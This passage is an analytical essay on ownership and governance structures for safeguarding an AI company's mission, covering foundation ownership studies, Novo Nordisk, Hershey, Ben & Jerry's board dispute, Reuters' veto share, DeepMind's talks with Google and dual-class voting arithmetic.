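The largest Danish study, *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) covered listed companies around the world. It counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes, and matched these companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry. The growth figures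 in the table come from an earlier Danish study that Thomsen reviews.

| Measure | Sample | Foundation-owned | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | Denmark, 2003–2012 | 30% | 10% |
| Equity as a share of assets | Denmark, 2003–2012 | 52% | 42% |
| Yearly growth | Denmark, 2000–2012 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Return on assets | Listed companies worldwide, 2001–2020 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
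| Tobin's q (market value of shares plus debt, divided by assets) | Listed companies worldwide, 2001–2020 | 1.63 | 1.32 |

More equity means less debt, so these companies can survive a longer run of losses. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, Thomsen and colleagues put the difference in equity at 11 percentage points compared with all other companies, 8 compared with large ones and 6 compared with family firms. Foundation-owned companies also had steadier ownership, and their managers left less often. But the foundations were apparently not passive, because when a company lost money, its managers were more likely to leave if a foundation owned it, except among the largest companies.

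The slower growth matters most for an AI company. Over twelve years, a company growing 4.8% a year becomes about 76% larger, compared with about 118% at 6.7% a year. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions that would dilute their stake and dislike borrowing to pay for them. Thomsen and colleagues add that the model suits companies whose own earnings can pay for much of their expansion. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have both committed to spending far more on computing than they earn.

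### How much selection could explain

Founders usually hand their companies to foundations late in life, about 30 years after starting them, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. This alone would make foundation-owned companies look more durable. To reduce this bias, Thomsen and colleagues looked only at companies that had reached age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

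This is a big gap, but selection could account for part of it. Foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average, against 38 for companies in general, and big companies tend to last longer. A founder is also more likely to set up a foundation for a sturdy business than for a struggling one. The study found no reliable difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in how often they closed or merged during the decade. A family may help a company survive about as well as a foundation does, at least while the family stays committed.

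Schröder and Thomsen reply that selection cannot explain the profits of listed companies, because the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average and no founder can see that far ahead. But selection can also happen later, because companies leave the sample when they fail or when their foundation gives up control. Britain's Wellcome Trust, for example, once controlled a successful drug company, but that company merged with Glaxo and the trust became a purely charitable foundation. A foundation that has kept control for 44 years has usually had a company worth keeping. Their paper does not claim that foundation ownership always causes better results.

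The most useful test compares companies before and after they change owners. One such Danish study, which Thomsen reviews, compared companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant difference in later performance. Investors in Germany seem mildly sceptical of foundation ownership. Share prices rose after 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake, and did not move significantly after 30 announcements of an increase. This suggests that foundation control does little financial harm to an established company, but there is much less evidence that it makes companies more profitable.

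The funding of this research deserves some caution too. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a 2019 correction, *Corrigendum*, that nine industrial foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, had helped pay for their study. They said the grant agreement guaranteed their scientific freedom. Several of the same foundations also funded Schröder and Thomsen. Other researchers' results from Germany are less favourable. One study found a significantly lower return on equity in foundation-owned companies, which may partly reflect their lower debt.

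Going public may weaken some of the benefits of foundation ownership, but the evidence is mixed. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than private ones of similar size and industry, and invested less. They suspect that outside shareholders push for short-term earnings even when they cannot outvote the foundation. However, an earlier study of Danish and Swedish companies found that listed foundation-owned companies did better than comparable listed companies, while unlisted ones did worse.

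### Novo Nordisk in 2025: the foundation replaces the board

In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to remake the company's board. Novo Nordisk had fallen behind its American rival Eli Lilly, its shares had slumped, and it had recently replaced its chief executive. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted much broader change.

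The two sides could not agree, and on October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand again. That left five of the 12 directors, four of whom employees had elected. The fifth was Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of the foundation's holding company. On November 14 shareholders elected the foundation's candidate for chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run Novo Nordisk and now headed the foundation. Outside investors owned almost 72% of the company but could not have blocked his election, because the foundation had 77% of the votes.

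The scale of the change surprised the market. One observer with nearly 20 years' experience told Fortune (2025) that they could not recall "such a large-scale shake-up all at once", especially at a company of Novo Nordisk's size. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023, the foundation did not have to reverse its decision. It had a former chief executive ready to take over the board, and its dispute was with the directors rather than with a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

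This is good evidence that a foundation can control a listed company in practice, and can act in less than four weeks. But the dispute was about how fast the company should change after losing ground to a competitor. An impatient investor might have made the same demand, so the case is poor evidence that a foundation will put a mission ahead of profit.

The foundation also had a lot of money at stake. Its grants depend partly on the results of its holding company, whose assets fell by 34% in 2025, mostly because Novo Nordisk's shares fell (BioSpace's *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*). A foundation that will never sell its company has to bear such losses, so even with a long horizon it has strong reasons to want the company's products to sell.

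Sørensen's appointment brought the foundation and Novo Nordisk closer together, which may hurt the company. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, found that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for example by having different people on the two boards. The paper suggests that distance lets a foundation's directors judge the company as an outside owner would. OpenAI has little of this distance, because most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

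### Hershey in 2002: the trustees try to sell

Among American companies, the chocolate maker Hershey comes closest to the Danish model. Its founder left control to a trust that supports a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the company. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's assets, and a sale would have let the trustees spread the risk.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, fought the plan because he thought the town and its workers would suffer. He told the court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust* calls this argument novel and says it turned the principles of trust law upside down. He won a preliminary injunction, and the trustees dropped the plan.

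Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used Hershey's share price to estimate the cost of the trust's control. The stock rose 25% on news of the planned sale, from $62.50 to $78.30, and fell back to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. They compared these moves with the returns investors would otherwise have expected and estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. They concluded that the state had preserved a bad ownership structure and made society worse off.

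The study's evidence supports the claim about shareholders much better than the claim about society. A buyer may pay a premium because it expects to run the company better, or because it expects to close factories or combine two businesses, and the share price does not reflect what workers and the town would lose. But the study does give a plausible estimate of what independence cost shareholders, since investors thought Hershey was worth about a quarter more if somebody could buy it.

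The trustees themselves wanted to sell, which is the more worrying fact for anyone designing a mission guardian. They could argue that the trust existed for the school's children, who did not need it to own a chocolate company. Only an elected official's intervention kept the company independent, and he intervened to protect the local community. State supervision can stop a guardian from giving up control, but the official may be defending something other than the guardian's stated purpose. Hershey has stayed independent since, and its board rejected a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez in 2016.

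### Why an American company cannot copy the Danish model

US tax law makes it hard for a private foundation to control a company. Since 1969, a foundation and its insiders, such as its main donors and their families, have been limited to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party demonstrably controls the company. According to Thomsen, a foundation that exceeds the limit first pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it still holds the excess when the legal deadline passes.

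Suppose a private foundation held 60% of a company worth $100 billion, all in ordinary voting shares. The foundation's excess would be 40% of the company, or $40 billion. The first tax would be $4 billion and the second $80 billion, which is more than the foundation's entire $60 billion stake.

Congress worried that foundations would neglect their charitable work to run businesses, and that those businesses would compete unfairly with companies whose owners paid tax. Thomsen cites the legal scholar Joel Fleishman, who thought other rules already dealt with most of these abuses and the limit was a mistake. Novo Nordisk's foundation both controls a drug company and gives away large sums, which supports Fleishman on the worry about neglecting charity. The Hershey study is a stronger argument against foundation control, because it suggests that trustees may leave a great deal of value unrealised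 for years.

The law has several exceptions, but none lets a private foundation do what Novo Nordisk's does:

- A foundation that receives shares as a gift or bequest normally has five years to reduce its stake, and can ask for five more.
- Since 2018 a foundation may own a business outright if it did not buy the shares, the business gives all its profits to charity, and the donor's family does not run it. Congress wrote this exception with the food company Newman's Own in mind. The foundation must hold all the voting stock, so the company cannot sell votes to the public, and it cannot keep profits to pay for growth.
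- The limit generally does not apply to public charities, which include schools and organisations with broad public support.

The OpenAI Foundation's control of its business depends on staying outside the limit or within an exception. Founders can also use an organisation that is not a private foundation. In 2022 the founder of the clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares, 2% of the stock, into a purpose trust and gave the rest to a type of nonprofit that the limit does not cover. Anthropic's trust is similar. Such a trust can hold decisive votes, but it gives up the tax advantages of a charity. Anthropic's also receives no dividends, and no public agency like Denmark's supervises it.

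### What foundation control leaves open

The Danish record is encouraging about independence. A foundation that cannot sell and holds three-quarters of the votes can prevent a takeover for more than a century. It can also tolerate lower profits for years. Both would help an AI company that needed to delay a product while its rivals went ahead.

But most of the foundations in this record have a different kind of mission from an AI safety company's. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, distinguishes between nonprofits that control a company for its income and nonprofits that control it to make the business itself follow a mission. The Carlsberg Foundation is largely in the first group. When Carlsberg sells more beer, the foundation has more to spend on science, so its mission and the company's profits rarely conflict. A nonprofit that controls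 an AI safety company belongs in the second group, because the mission concerns how the company makes and sells its main product.

None of these studies measures how often a foundation made its company give up a profitable product on principle. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were more likely to state a purpose beyond profit, but companies can easily publish such statements. Thomsen and colleagues describe preserving the company as an industrial foundation's most important goal. A board with that duty would have good reason to resist a halt that threatened the company's survival, even if safety required it. An AI company that copied the model would need a charter that put safety above the company's survival, and the Danish studies offer no evidence on how well such a charter would work.

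*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives purpose a larger role, arguing that it drives profit in nonprofits and that a shared purpose can motivate employees in place of company stock. It adds that shareholder control and performance pay may undermine that motivation. If this is right, AI companies' heavy use of stock to pay staff creates a problem that a foundation cannot solve on its own.

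How well a foundation protects a company also depends on how well the foundation's board does its job. In the Netherlands, companies have used foundations mainly to fend off takeovers, and managers often effectively controlled the foundation. Thomsen reports that one of these foundations held 63% of the votes at the retailer Ahold, where the structure played a part in an accounting scandal. In Italy, local politicians dominated many of the foundations that owned banks, and those banks had more bad loans and less capital than others.

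*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) describes the typical foundation board as one that chooses its own members, earns nothing from the company's profits, and answers to nobody who can replace it. That keeps investors from capturing the board. It also means that only a regulator or a court can intervene if the members lose interest in the mission or come to see it as the company's managers do.

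## Deciding who can remove the guardians

A mission guardian must be able to resist investors, so investors should not be able to dismiss it whenever they disagree. But a guardian whom nobody can dismiss may misread its mission or start a fight it then loses. Founders who give a trust or foundation power over their company therefore have to decide who can remove the people running that trust or foundation, and on what grounds.

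Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and achieving the opposite of their mission. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". They count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the charities that control those companies depend on their profits.

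In their view, guardians failed at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back. The sample is only three companies, so the argument depends heavily on what happened at Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes he writes about.

### The board that Unilever could not replace

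Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a progressive social mission. They took it public in 1984 and kept control through a second class of shares. By 1999 the stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company.

To get the deal, Unilever accepted an independent board at its new subsidiary. Unilever could fill two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported. The independent directors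 could therefore object to decisions but had no staff to carry out their own.

This arrangement lasted two decades without an open conflict, though the directors sometimes considered suing. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, after the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If that account is right, the guardians privately made the owner accept a cost for the sake of the mission.

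### The decision on the West Bank

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids a company to discriminate between customers by location, so he could hardly stop selling in the settlements without also stopping sales in Israel.

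On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had wanted a statement without that promise, and told NBC that the published statement did not reflect its position.

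More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund sold $111 million of stock. Zinger sued in the United States, and customers brought class actions in Israel.

Unilever ended Zinger's lawsuit in June 2022 by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent board sued to stop the transfer. The merger agreement provided that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. But a federal judge refused to grant one that August because the company had not shown it would suffer such harm (DiNapoli and Stempel, 2022, *Ben & Jerry's loses bid to halt sales in West Bank*). Food Dive quotes the judge as calling the harm "too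 speculative".

### How much the boycott cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter say that Unilever's shares, worth about $150 billion in total, lost almost $10 billion within a very short period around the announcement. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure measures the effect of the boycott, because other bad news reached investors at the same time.

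Unilever published disappointing results three days after the announcement. The paper's source for the fall in the share price is a press report whose headline gives rising commodity prices as the cause. The longer period includes January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's £50 billion bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Separating these causes would require a share-price analysis like the one Klick and Sitkoff did for Hershey, and the paper does not include one.

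The direct effects look much smaller than $10 billion. Gioino puts the states' share sales at almost $1 billion, or about 0.7% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought those shares. Ben & Jerry's brings in roughly $1 billion a year, while Unilever's sales in 2021 exceeded €50 billion, so losing every Ben & Jerry's customer would have cut revenue by about 2%. The boycott could still have done more damage if it convinced investors that Unilever's managers had lost control or cared too little about profit. In early 2022, the fund manager Terry Smith accused them of a "ludicrous" obsession with social issues. But nobody has shown that the dispute cost shareholders anything close to $10 billion.

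The paper also links the dispute to the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, and to Unilever's decision to spin off the ice cream business. When Jope announced his retirement in September 2022, Reuters linked it to the failed GSK bid and to the activist investor Nelson Peltz joining the board. Peltz had advised Jope to end the boycott, but his fund buys into underperforming companies in general.

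In March 2024 Unilever said it would separate all its ice cream brands, including Magnum, Wall's and Breyers, into a new company. Unlike Unilever's soaps and sauces, ice cream needs a frozen supply chain, which was reason enough for the split. Fried and Reiter say only that Unilever's wish to escape the independent board "may well have" contributed to the decision.

### Whether the board defeated itself

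The second half of the paper's charge is that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is largely true of sales in Israel, where Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, ended up owning the local business.

But Unilever transferred the rights over the board's objection, and the directors argued that the merger agreement had given them the final say on such a threat to the brand. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, argues that this structure leaves the mission exposed because an owner with different motives can mistreat the subsidiary unchecked, and that the law should impose duties on the owner. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power.

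The directors also won concessions in a December 2022 settlement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year on the almonds or the farmers for at least ten years. The two sides soon disputed these payments, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

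Fried and Reiter argue that the West Bank decision lay outside the board's mandate. They describe the historical mission as including sustainability, charity and opposition to certain ingredients, and the charter calls the mission "nonpartisan". However, the same passage of the charter commits the company to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities", which gives the directors a reasonable defence. An AI company's guardians could face the same problem, because phrases such as "the long-term benefit of humanity" are even more open to dispute.

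### How the owner emptied the board

The ice cream business became The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which listed its shares in December 2025. Magnum had no right to dismiss the independent directors, so it amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of business integrity. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

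The directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Fried and Reiter still classify the directors as "fully insulated", meaning investors had no agreed way to dismiss them. They point out that the removals are being challenged in court and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. But if an owner can remove a whole board by rewriting the eligibility rules, the directors' security depends on the clause governing who can amend those rules.

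In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation could sue on the company's behalf, Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments. Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, reported that Castel acknowledged the board's authority over parts of the business was "in tension" with its limited power to sue. The negotiators in 2000 had given the guardians responsibilities without a secure way to enforce them.

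Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*). The new directors have worked on civil rights, free speech, and environmental and economic justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Their backgrounds suit the mission, but directors who have seen how their predecessors left may be slower to confront the owner.

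Magnum has accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

The foundation received about $5 million a year from Ben & Jerry's until June 2025, when Unilever stopped the payments and accused the foundation's trustees of resisting "basic oversight". In July 2026 Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026). The foundation now says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding, which Magnum calls a "mischaracterization". Removing the guardians has not visibly hurt the business so far. The brand's sales grew by 9% in the first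 nine months of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns* (Brady, 2026).

### The case for letting investors dismiss guardians

Fried and Reiter prefer a structure in which a large enough majority of investors can dismiss the guardians, a right they call a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know they can be dismissed will push the company towards its mission but stop short of steps that nearly all investors would strongly oppose. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off".

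The paper accepts that this makes guardians weaker, but argues that they would still be useful in an emergency because most investors would not want to dismiss people trying to prevent a disaster that really endangered humanity. Investors who did want to dismiss them might fear public anger or government intervention. Investors would be most likely to use their power when the guardians were plainly being unreasonable.

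The paper's main example is Anthropic, whose stockholders could override its trust before the listing. Fried and Reiter write that they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a meltdown, though they are confident that the kill switch makes one much less likely. Anthropic's record is little evidence either way, because the trust's appointees first held a majority of the board in April 2026, less than three weeks before the paper's date, so investors had had almost nothing to restrain. Under the thresholds in force from November 2025, the founders could probably also have blocked an override. The right was therefore closer to a joint power of founders and investors than to one that investors held alone.

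### Why investors might dismiss guardians who are right

The claim that investors would not remove the guardians in a real emergency assumes that investors would recognise one. Guardians are most useful when the evidence is disputed and a halt is expensive. They may have seen confidential test results that investors have not. Investors who think the danger is imaginary will consider the guardians unreasonable even when the guardians are right.

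Investors might vote to dismiss the guardians even if everyone agreed about the danger. Suppose releasing a model would add $200 billion to a company's value but would carry a 1% chance of an accident that did $50 trillion of damage around the world. The expected damage is $500 billion, so the guardians should block the release. If the company's investors bore 5% of the damage, their expected loss would be only $25 billion, against a gain of $200 billion. They would profit from dismissing the guardians, and most of the expected damage would fall on people with no vote.

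A higher threshold makes it harder to dismiss the guardians but does not change investors' incentives. The protection depends on who holds enough shares to block a dismissal and whether they still agree with the guardians. A threshold offers no protection at a company with a single shareholder. A kill switch at Ben & Jerry's would have let Unilever, its sole shareholder, dismiss the board at any time.

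Despite this objection, there are reasons to make guardians removable. They can be wrong about a danger, lose interest or use the company for causes of their own, and a company facing weaker rivals may do more for safety by staying in business. But the power to remove guardians can be separate from the power to choose their successors. OpenAI's shareholders can remove some directors by a two-thirds vote, but the nonprofit fills the empty seats. A company could instead let investors ask a court or an independent panel to remove a guardian for misconduct or neglect, but not for disagreeing over a safety decision. The public agency that supervises Denmark's foundations already has a similar role.

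These alternatives are slower than a shareholder vote and may put investors off. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. They add that guardians at one or two companies would do society little good, because rivals would quickly take up the profitable projects those companies abandoned. That argument supports regulating the whole industry, but guardians could still be useful at a company that leads its rivals, since even a short delay could give others time to prepare.

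### The Reuters veto share

Founders can also make guardians less threatening by giving them less to do. When the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, its newspaper owners wanted to stop a government, a rival or a media magnate from taking it over. They created a single Founders Share and gave it to a separate company, whose directors act as trustees of principles that include independence and freedom from bias. Reuters' articles of association also limited any one shareholder to less than 15% of the company.

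The trustees' Founders Share matters only in an emergency. They do not run Reuters, choose its editors or approve its stories. If someone tried to gain control, which the articles defined as 30% of the votes, the Founders Share would carry enough votes to defeat all the other shareholders combined. A buyer with 40% of the votes who called a meeting to replace the board would lose. The trustees could use the same power to stop other shareholders from changing the rights of the Founders Share.

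A major test came in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined group, far above the 15% limit. Under Reuters' principles, the company should never pass into the hands of a single interest. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they decided that it would make Reuters stronger and gave Woodbridge an exemption. In return, Woodbridge promised to support the principles, and the whole of Thomson Reuters adopted them. The merger closed in April 2008, and the Founders Share remained in place.

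The trustees therefore kept their veto but gave up the dispersed ownership it was supposed to protect. They may have been right, because Reuters was smaller than its main competitor, Bloomberg, and a weak news agency can lose its independence in other ways. But a veto only allows its holders to block a sale and doesn't require them to do so. The British government similarly gave up a veto share in the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, and Ford bought the company.

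A veto of this kind is easier to keep than a power to direct a company. Its holders rarely use it, so investors lose little in ordinary years and have little reason to campaign against it. The holders need no staff to enforce it, since blocking a takeover leaves the company as it was. Trustees can also tell fairly clearly when to use it, because counting a buyer's votes is easier than judging whether a product harms humanity.

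How a veto takes effect matters as much as what it covers. Ben & Jerry's directors had a contractual veto over uses of the brand, so when Unilever ignored their objection, they had to go to court. The Founders Share works through votes at a shareholders' meeting, so a resolution the trustees oppose fails unless someone persuades a court to overturn the result.

An AI company could use a veto share to block a takeover, a change of mission or the sale of its most capable models. The share would not stop the existing managers from releasing something dangerous. Holders of a veto over releases would need technical staff and early access to test results, and they would have to make decisions often. Each refusal could cost the company billions, so investors would have the same reasons to remove these holders as any other powerful guardian.

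### DeepMind's attempt to become independent after a sale

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to agree on safeguards with an owner that already had full control. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. It promised the founders that it would not put their technology to military use and would set up an ethics board. Outsiders never learned who sat on that board, and it reportedly met only once.

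DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. According to press reports, they thought a single company should not control the most powerful AI. One of their proposals was a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Google would have kept paying for the research while giving up much of its control over the results. In April 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff the talks with Google had ended without an agreement.

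Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. DeepMind also relied on Google's computers. Its founders could have resigned, but the research, the name and the contracts with staff would have stayed with Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge.

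In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing its new principles. He may have changed his mind about military uses as the world changed. But if he had opposed the decision, he would have had no vote to stop it, because he and his co-founders had sold all their shares in DeepMind before securing any lasting power over the company.

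## Selling shares to the public while keeping the votes

Unlike DeepMind's founders, founders who take a company public can sell most of its shares and still keep control by using dual-class stock. This means the company has two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. Usually the public buys shares with one vote each, while founders and other insiders keep shares with ten. Every share has the same claim on profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a listed company this way, but in the United States the extra votes usually belong to the founders.

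### How few shares a majority needs

Suppose the founders own a fraction f of the company, each of their shares carries k votes, and every other share carries one. Their portion of the votes is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If the founders own a fraction f of the company's shares, with k votes per share, and every other share has one vote, they hold a majority when kf is greater than 1 − f, or when f is greater than 1/(k + 1). They need more than about 9.1% of the shares at ten votes a share, and more than about 4.8% at twenty.

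| Founders' share of the company | Their votes at 10 votes a share | Their votes at 20 votes a share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 64% | 78% |
| 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 3% | 24% | 38% |

Amazon went public with one vote per share. In 2024 its founder, Jeff Bezos, had 11% of the shares and 11% of the votes, according to Tallarita's *Dual-Class Contracting* (2024). If his shares had carried ten votes each, he would have had about 55% of the votes.

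Founders can lose control by giving their shares away. In about 80% of the charters Tallarita examined, a high-vote share becomes an ordinary share when it passes to anyone other than entities tied to the holder or, in some charters, family. If founders own 15% of a company in shares with ten votes each and give four-fifths of them to independent charities, the proportion that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away, their stake falls to 3% and their votes fall from 64% to 24%. They would need more than 32 votes a share to keep a majority.

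New shares also dilute the founders' votes, unless those shares have no votes. Suppose the founders own 15% of a company and hold 64% of the votes. If the company doubles its share count by issuing one-vote shares, they end up with 7.5% of the company and 45% of the votes. If the new shares are non-voting, the founders still have 64% of the votes.

### How the best-known structures differ

Meta has the standard design, in which some shares carry ten votes and others carry one. Mark Zuckerberg had 24% of the shares and 58% of the votes when the company, then called Facebook, went public in 2012. Five years later he had 14% of the shares and 60% of the votes. A founder's voting power can rise while his shareholding falls because ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when other early holders sell them, leaving the founder with a larger fraction of the remaining ten-vote shares.

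Alphabet, Google's parent company, added a class of shares with no votes. In 2024 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had 6% of the shares and 52% of the votes. If the non-voting shares had carried one vote each, the founders would have had about 39% of the votes. When a fraction n of a company's shares are non-voting and each founder share carries k votes to the other voting shares' one, founders need only (1 − n)/(k + 1) of the company for a majority. If half the shares are non-voting and founder shares carry ten votes each, that is about 4.5%.

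Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold nonvoting shares to the public in 2017, so its founders could sell any number of such shares without losing voting power. According to Lund's *Nonvoting Shares and Efficient Corporate Governance* (2019), Snap priced the shares above the range it had first proposed, and they rose 44% on the first day, although critics had expected investors to punish the company.

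Two separate provisions protect Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The first is Class B stock, which carries ten votes per share. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts Musk's stake at about 42% of the company and more than 80% of the votes. The second is a right for Class B holders to elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists (Council of Institutional Investors, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Musk could therefore sell almost his whole stake and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares. As with Anthropic's trust, new shares do not dilute this right. Tallarita found comparable rights in only 5.5% of charters.

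The data company Palantir fixed its founders' percentage of the votes directly. Its Class F shares carry a variable number of votes and belong to a voting trust set up by Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, according to Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1*. The number adjusts so that the founders generally have 49.999999% of all votes, as long as they keep a minimum stake. For example, if other shareholders have 900 million votes and the founders' other shares carry 400 million, Class F carries about 500 million. If the founders then sell 100 million one-vote shares to the public, Class F rises to about 700 million votes.

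The total falls short of half by one vote in a hundred million, so an opponent would need nearly every other shareholder to vote the same way. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* pointed out that Anthropic's founder share, which carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote on most matters, follows the same idea. This design suits founders who plan to give most of their shares away, but it also lets people with very little money at stake control the company.

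### Why founders have to act before the listing

American stock exchanges let a company go public with unequal voting rights but do not let a listed company take votes away from its existing shareholders. Adams and Ferreira trace this policy to a long dispute. In 1898 the International Silver Company authorised the first American non-voting common stock. After a wave of similar issues in the 1920s, critics objected so strongly that the New York Stock Exchange stopped listing such shares in 1926. In the 1980s, companies that feared takeovers began switching to unequal voting rights after listing. The SEC adopted a rule to stop them, but a court struck it down, and the exchanges agreed on the present policy in 1994.

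Suppose a listed company has one vote per share and its founders own 15%. Giving each founder share ten votes would cut the public's portion of the votes from 85% to 36%. The policy is meant to prevent such changes, but it still allows a company to issue new non-voting shares, because these leave existing votes intact. Founders who have extra votes when the company lists can therefore strengthen their control later, as Google's did. Other founders have few ways to gain similar control after listing.

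Musk's carmaker, Tesla, listed with one vote per share, so he has had to ask for more stock to get more votes. He has complained that Tesla's shareholders could oust him after he builds "a robot army". At SpaceX, Morningstar observes, he got the control he wanted.

A private company can negotiate with a limited number of investors, many of whom are eager for it to go public and may accept less voting power to make that happen. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founder share before it went public.

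### What controlled company status waives

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. It exempts controlled companies from rules requiring a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees for pay and director nominations, though they must still have an independent audit committee. SpaceX said it would use these exemptions.

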